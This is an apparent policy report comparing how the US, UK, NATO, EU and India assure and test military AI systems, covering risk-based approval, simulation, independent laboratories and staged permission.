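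Each major part of the ministry, such as the Army or the procurement agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must also send a yearly statement of "AI Ethical Assurance", backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When developers hand a system over to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. That officer must also be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy, which could be difficult if an American company won't share its training data.

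A project team rates the ethical risk of each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

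A cheap system can therefore be referred to a minister if it is dangerous enough, whereas the American test office has to oversee a programme mainly when it is expensive.

The weakness is that the directive tells teams to rate residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and working as intended. Suppose the vehicle detector would be a severe risk by itself but only a moderate one if analysts caught nine in ten of its wrong alerts. If the team assumes that they will, officials inside the organisation can approve the detector without having to show it to anyone more senior. An operational test might later show that analysts catch only four in ten. It would be safer to give a project no credit for a safeguard until someone has tested it. Outsiders also can't check how teams arrive at their ratings, because the ministry hasn't released the risk-assessment toolkit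 to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from an ethics tool developed with the ministry's science laboratory.

The rules on evidence are better. Teams must set performance targets for the conditions of use and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and verification by another team. They must test across the whole operating envelope, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it.

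When developers update a model, testers must check its existing behaviour as well as the new behaviour, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses something it had learned earlier. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

A British team is less likely to miss these rules than an American one, which has to look for much of the same advice in the supplementary guidance that Lugo and Davis examined.

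The directive sets no numerical requirements, however. A unit must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean every day or once a year. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that neither this duty nor the duty to keep assuring a modified model is yet reflected in contracts. A company could therefore deliver a detector that keeps no logs, and the brigade required to monitor it would have no means of doing so.

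### British practice

No outside audit of the directive seems to be public. The nearest thing is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises statements from its own organisations. Seventeen of the organisations had appointed a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry describes the work as "at a formative stage". Every statement mentioned the shortage of qualified people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge.

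The ministry concluded in this self-assessment that governance matched the level of AI activity. But it didn't publish an error rate for any system, or how many systems its organisations had assessed, refused or halted. It also promised to act on recommendations that it left out of the published version. The assessment contains less about individual projects than GAO's survey did.

The senior officers are responsible for making sure that the right processes exist, but they don't test or certify anything themselves, so they depend on the same scarce specialists as everyone else. The directive recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but doesn't require it.

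Researchers Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the UK's JSP 936 directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether the evidence is adequate and how people work with AI. They concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Their review covers the text of the rules, so it can't show how often teams fail to follow them.

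Some uses of AI leave no central record to audit. The ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that it doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to check the output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may be consistent with the directive, which exempts low-risk office tools and makes their users responsible for checking. But if staff rely on a wrong AI summary when they write a policy on targeting, an investigator may never discover where the mistake came from.

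The ministry invites outside criticism through an ethics panel that includes academics, people from industry and a weapons campaigner. The panel advises on policy and doesn't inspect systems. Its December 2025 meeting was its first in ten months, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Members asked to meet more often and raised the problem of tracing many small AI contributions to one decision.

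Britain is also under growing pressure to move faster. In June 2026 the defence secretary and other leaders told staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI" in a letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They aim to make frontier models available at every level of classification as soon as possible. They also plan to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". This would be very useful if it were ready before the models were made available, but the letter gives no date for it.

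### NATO, the European Union and India

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In early 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard, which it hoped to finish that year. In November 2024 the British directive still described the standard as under development, and no finished version seems to be public. Meanwhile, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025.

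A shared certificate could save allies a lot of repeated testing. For example, a Dutch unit could use a British detector without redoing every test. For the unit to rely on it safely, the certificate would have to specify the model version, camera and terrain, and lapse when any of them changed. If it showed only that the developer had followed good procedures, the Dutch unit would learn little from it about how the detector performs over Dutch fields.

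The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopted the vehicle detector, the law could apply to that use, but an army could keep using the same software without being covered. The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy defence AI in 2025. The paper can help ministries agree on terms and methods, but it is advisory, so each government still decides what to test.

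In October 2024, India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, based on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. A framework written specifically for evaluation is a good start, because developers learn early what evaluators will ask. No results from it seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped or changed a system.

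### The bodies Congress ordered

The 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to create three bodies for AI. The most important for testing is a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models, under US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires a steering committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists now.

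| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Create the steering committee |
| 1 June 2026 | Create the assessment team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organisations for different kinds of AI application |
| 31 January 2027 | Submit the steering committee's report and publish the unclassified part |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

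Section 1534 adds a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for training and trying out AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the task force will set standard requirements for sandboxes across the Defense Department. Testers could use a sandbox to run an agent without giving it access to a real network, but someone would still have to supply the test tasks and the correct answers.

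As of August the Pentagon hadn't set up the three bodies that Congress had authorised to help with testing. It doesn't seem to have announced any of them since, though one or more may exist. The law is little help in finding out about the assessment team, because it requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step but sets no deadline for completing the steps.

The Chief Digital and AI Officer, who is to lead the team, runs an office that the Pentagon renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November. The department said the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

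The team's planned membership is a bigger concern than its leader's title. Congress listed information officers, AI officers, and the officials who buy equipment, but not the operational test office. The defense secretary can add members and should add that office. Otherwise, the testing standard will be written mostly by people whose job is to get AI into use. Congress also requires the team both to help evaluate models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement", and these two purposes may conflict.

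The framework should be useful. It must include performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models, and the team must assess riskier uses in more depth. The Pentagon will also be able to rely on other federal agencies' assessments, which could spare testers some repeated work on commercial models.

However, the duty to assess existing systems covers only "major" ones, defined as those used by at least 500 people in the department each year. An office chatbot will easily qualify, but a vehicle detector that 40 analysts in one brigade use to nominate targets won't, no matter how many people its errors could kill. Congress could fix this by extending the duty to any system that contributes to the use of force, regardless of the number of users.

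The timetable is also tight. Assessors would have seven months after the framework was finished to examine the major systems. If a quarter of the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI were major systems, they would have to examine about 95, or nearly one every two days. They would probably have to rely on programme offices' own paperwork for most of them.

The steering committee, whose members include the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chiefs of the services, will look at where AI is heading, what adversaries may do with it and how commanders could override it. Its members are senior enough to get money for testing. Of the three, only this committee clearly has to produce something for the public. Its report is due by the end of January, so outsiders will at least know if it is late.

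In June, Trump ordered standard test methods and a plan for an AI test range. By early December there was no public sign of either, although the methods may still be in internal review.

### Continuous testing with simulation

In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon stop leaving most tests until a weapon's design is nearly complete. Major programmes that hadn't yet delivered were expected to take about 12 years on average to provide a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Leading companies instead work in short cycles, in which they build a basic version, test it, ask users about it and improve it. Much of the testing uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product that engineers update as the design changes.

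Testers would help write the contract for a drone that carries the vehicle detector, so that it gave them access to the contractor's digital twin. They would then run every new version of the detector through thousands of simulated flights with different weather, terrain and camouflage. They would fly the real drone in the conditions where the simulation showed the worst results, correct the simulation wherever it had been wrong, and repeat. Once units had the drone, footage of its mistakes would become new test scenes. The Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges this way and can simulate weather that the range doesn't have that day.

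GAO found that Pentagon policy already included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but few of them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO's proposals would therefore change less for a program like Maven than for AI inside an aircraft or a missile. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

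Testers told GAO that they rely on programmes to pay for digital tools, and that some programmes can't afford them. This arrangement also threatens the independence of testing. If a contractor trains a detector on simulated snow and then supplies the same simulated snow for the test, the detector may pass because the training and test data contain the same error.

The more serious difficulty is that extra simulated flights can't reveal an error in the simulation. Suppose the detector finds 95% of vehicles in 100,000 simulated flights. Chance alone would move that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the real figure could still be 80%. To find out, testers can fly some missions for real, simulate the same missions and correct for the difference:

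estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) on the matched flights

Suppose each flight has one vehicle to find. In 200 matched flights, the real detector finds 160 vehicles and the simulated one finds 186, a difference of 13 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 95 − 13, or 82%. Its margin of error depends on how often the two detectors disagree about individual flights. If the simulated detector found 30 vehicles that the real one missed, and missed four that the real one found, the margin is about 5.4 points either way. The 200 real flights alone give a margin of 5.5 points, so adding the 100,000 simulated flights reduces it by only about 0.1 points.

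If the real detector finds 184 vehicles and disagrees with the simulation on only four flights, the margin of error falls to about 2 points, roughly half of what the real flights alone would give. Simulation is therefore most useful where testers have already shown that it matches reality, which they have to show again for each new sensor and type of terrain.

Richard and colleagues write that a sound case for relying on a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from the test conditions applies to the system as fielded. A large number of simulated flights can make the evidence look so strong that nobody examines this argument. Even so, continuous testing is the most practical way to keep up with frequent updates, provided the Pentagon pays for regular real flights as well as simulation.

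### Independent laboratories

Another option is for an outside laboratory, at a university or non-profit research centre, to test models for the whole department. It would collect test footage and keep it secret from developers. Programme offices would send each new version to the laboratory, which would report the error rates to the office and to the commanders who planned to use the system. The laboratory's contract would prevent the office from withholding bad results.

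A laboratory could build up expertise that no single programme can afford. Several military test organisations told GAO that they have trouble matching private-sector pay, and a research centre may have more freedom on pay. Britain's AI Security Institute showed with Mythos 5 how much skilled outsiders can find, although it is part of the government and had unusually good access to the model.

Testers from outside the Pentagon aren't necessarily independent of it. A laboratory that depended on yearly Pentagon contracts could reasonably fear losing them after an embarrassing report, since Hegseth ended contractor support for the operational test office within days in 2025. Many research centres also build military systems and would be judging work by their own colleagues or customers. Congress could reduce both problems by funding the laboratory separately for several years at a time and barring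 it from testing anything it had helped to build.

The laboratory would also have to account for luck when a buyer uses its scores to choose among many models. Suppose it tests 24 models on 400 cases each, and every model's true accuracy is 90%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 93%, and the Pentagon might switch vendors for an improvement that doesn't exist. The laboratory should therefore retest the top-scoring model on new cases before anyone relies on its score.

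An outside laboratory is best suited to measurements that many units need, such as how well a detector recognises common vehicles. If a test uses a single headquarters' reports, officers there would still have to write the reference answers, but the laboratory could run the test and keep the scores.

### Staged permission

Under staged permission, officials approve a system for a small, low-risk use and extend the approval as evidence accumulates. A brigade could adopt the vehicle detector in three stages:

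| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The detector runs, but analysts don't see its alerts | Its error rates over the brigade's own terrain |
| Checked | Analysts see alerts and confirm each one with a second source | How many wrong alerts the analysts catch |
| Routine | Analysts pass on alerts after their own review | Continued monitoring |

At each stage, officials would write down what they were claiming and what supported it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising evidence around explicit claims and keeping it up to date while the system is in use. One claim might be that, in snow, the detector marks fewer than one ambulance in a hundred as an armoured vehicle. If monitoring showed this was no longer true, the detector would go back a stage at once, without waiting for a committee to decide.

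This design falls between fielding a system everywhere and keeping it in the laboratory. The brigade gets some benefit early, and testers get footage from the place where the detector will be used.

An AI model may be replaced before it qualifies for wider use. Suppose each move to a higher stage requires 299 labelled cases without a dangerous error, and the brigade can label ten a day. The two moves needed to reach routine use then take 60 days. If a new version arrives every four months and has to start again from the first stage, each version spends half its life in routine use, but if one arrives every two months, no version reaches routine use.

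Officials could shorten the process by saving the labelled cases and running each new version on them, which might take only hours. A version that did at least as well as the one before it could skip the shadow stage. It should still spend some time in the checked stage, because old footage can't show whether analysts will trust its alerts too much.

Repeated attempts are another risk. A detector with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If its developers test it five times, making only small changes that don't help, the chance that it passes at least once is about 23%. Officials should count all the attempts and demand more cases after each failure.

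Staged permission is also hard to maintain in a war. A commander under attack will want to skip to routine use, and may be right to if the alternative is missing incoming missiles. Officials could allow such exceptions for two weeks at a time and require the unit to keep its logs. Someone would have to review the results before each renewal.

### The regimes compared

Britain has the clearest general rule on retesting after an update, while testers are most independent in the United States, at least for its largest programmes. None of the regimes regularly publishes error rates for the AI systems it covers.

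| Regime | Who assesses | Independence | Legal force | Retesting after updates | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States now | Developers, service test agencies and, for some programmes, the operational test office | Partial, as the test office works for the defense secretary | Statute for major programmes, mostly department policy for other AI | Largely a matter of judgement | Annual test report and GAO audits, with few AI results |
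| US assessment framework (due 2027) | The defense secretary, using the new team's framework | Low, as the AI adoption office leads the team | Statute | Framework must set validation periods | Briefings to Congress |
| Britain | Project teams, with a separate team to verify models | Low, as outside ethics checks are only recommended | Binding ministry policy that teams can tailor | Required for old and new behaviour | The directive and a general progress report |
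| NATO | Not settled | Not settled | Agreed principles, no finished public standard | Not settled | The principles |
| European Union | National defence ministries | Varies by country | Advice only, as the AI Act excludes military use | No common rule | A white paper |
| India | Developers and military evaluators | Unclear | Guidelines | Unclear | The framework's principles, no results |
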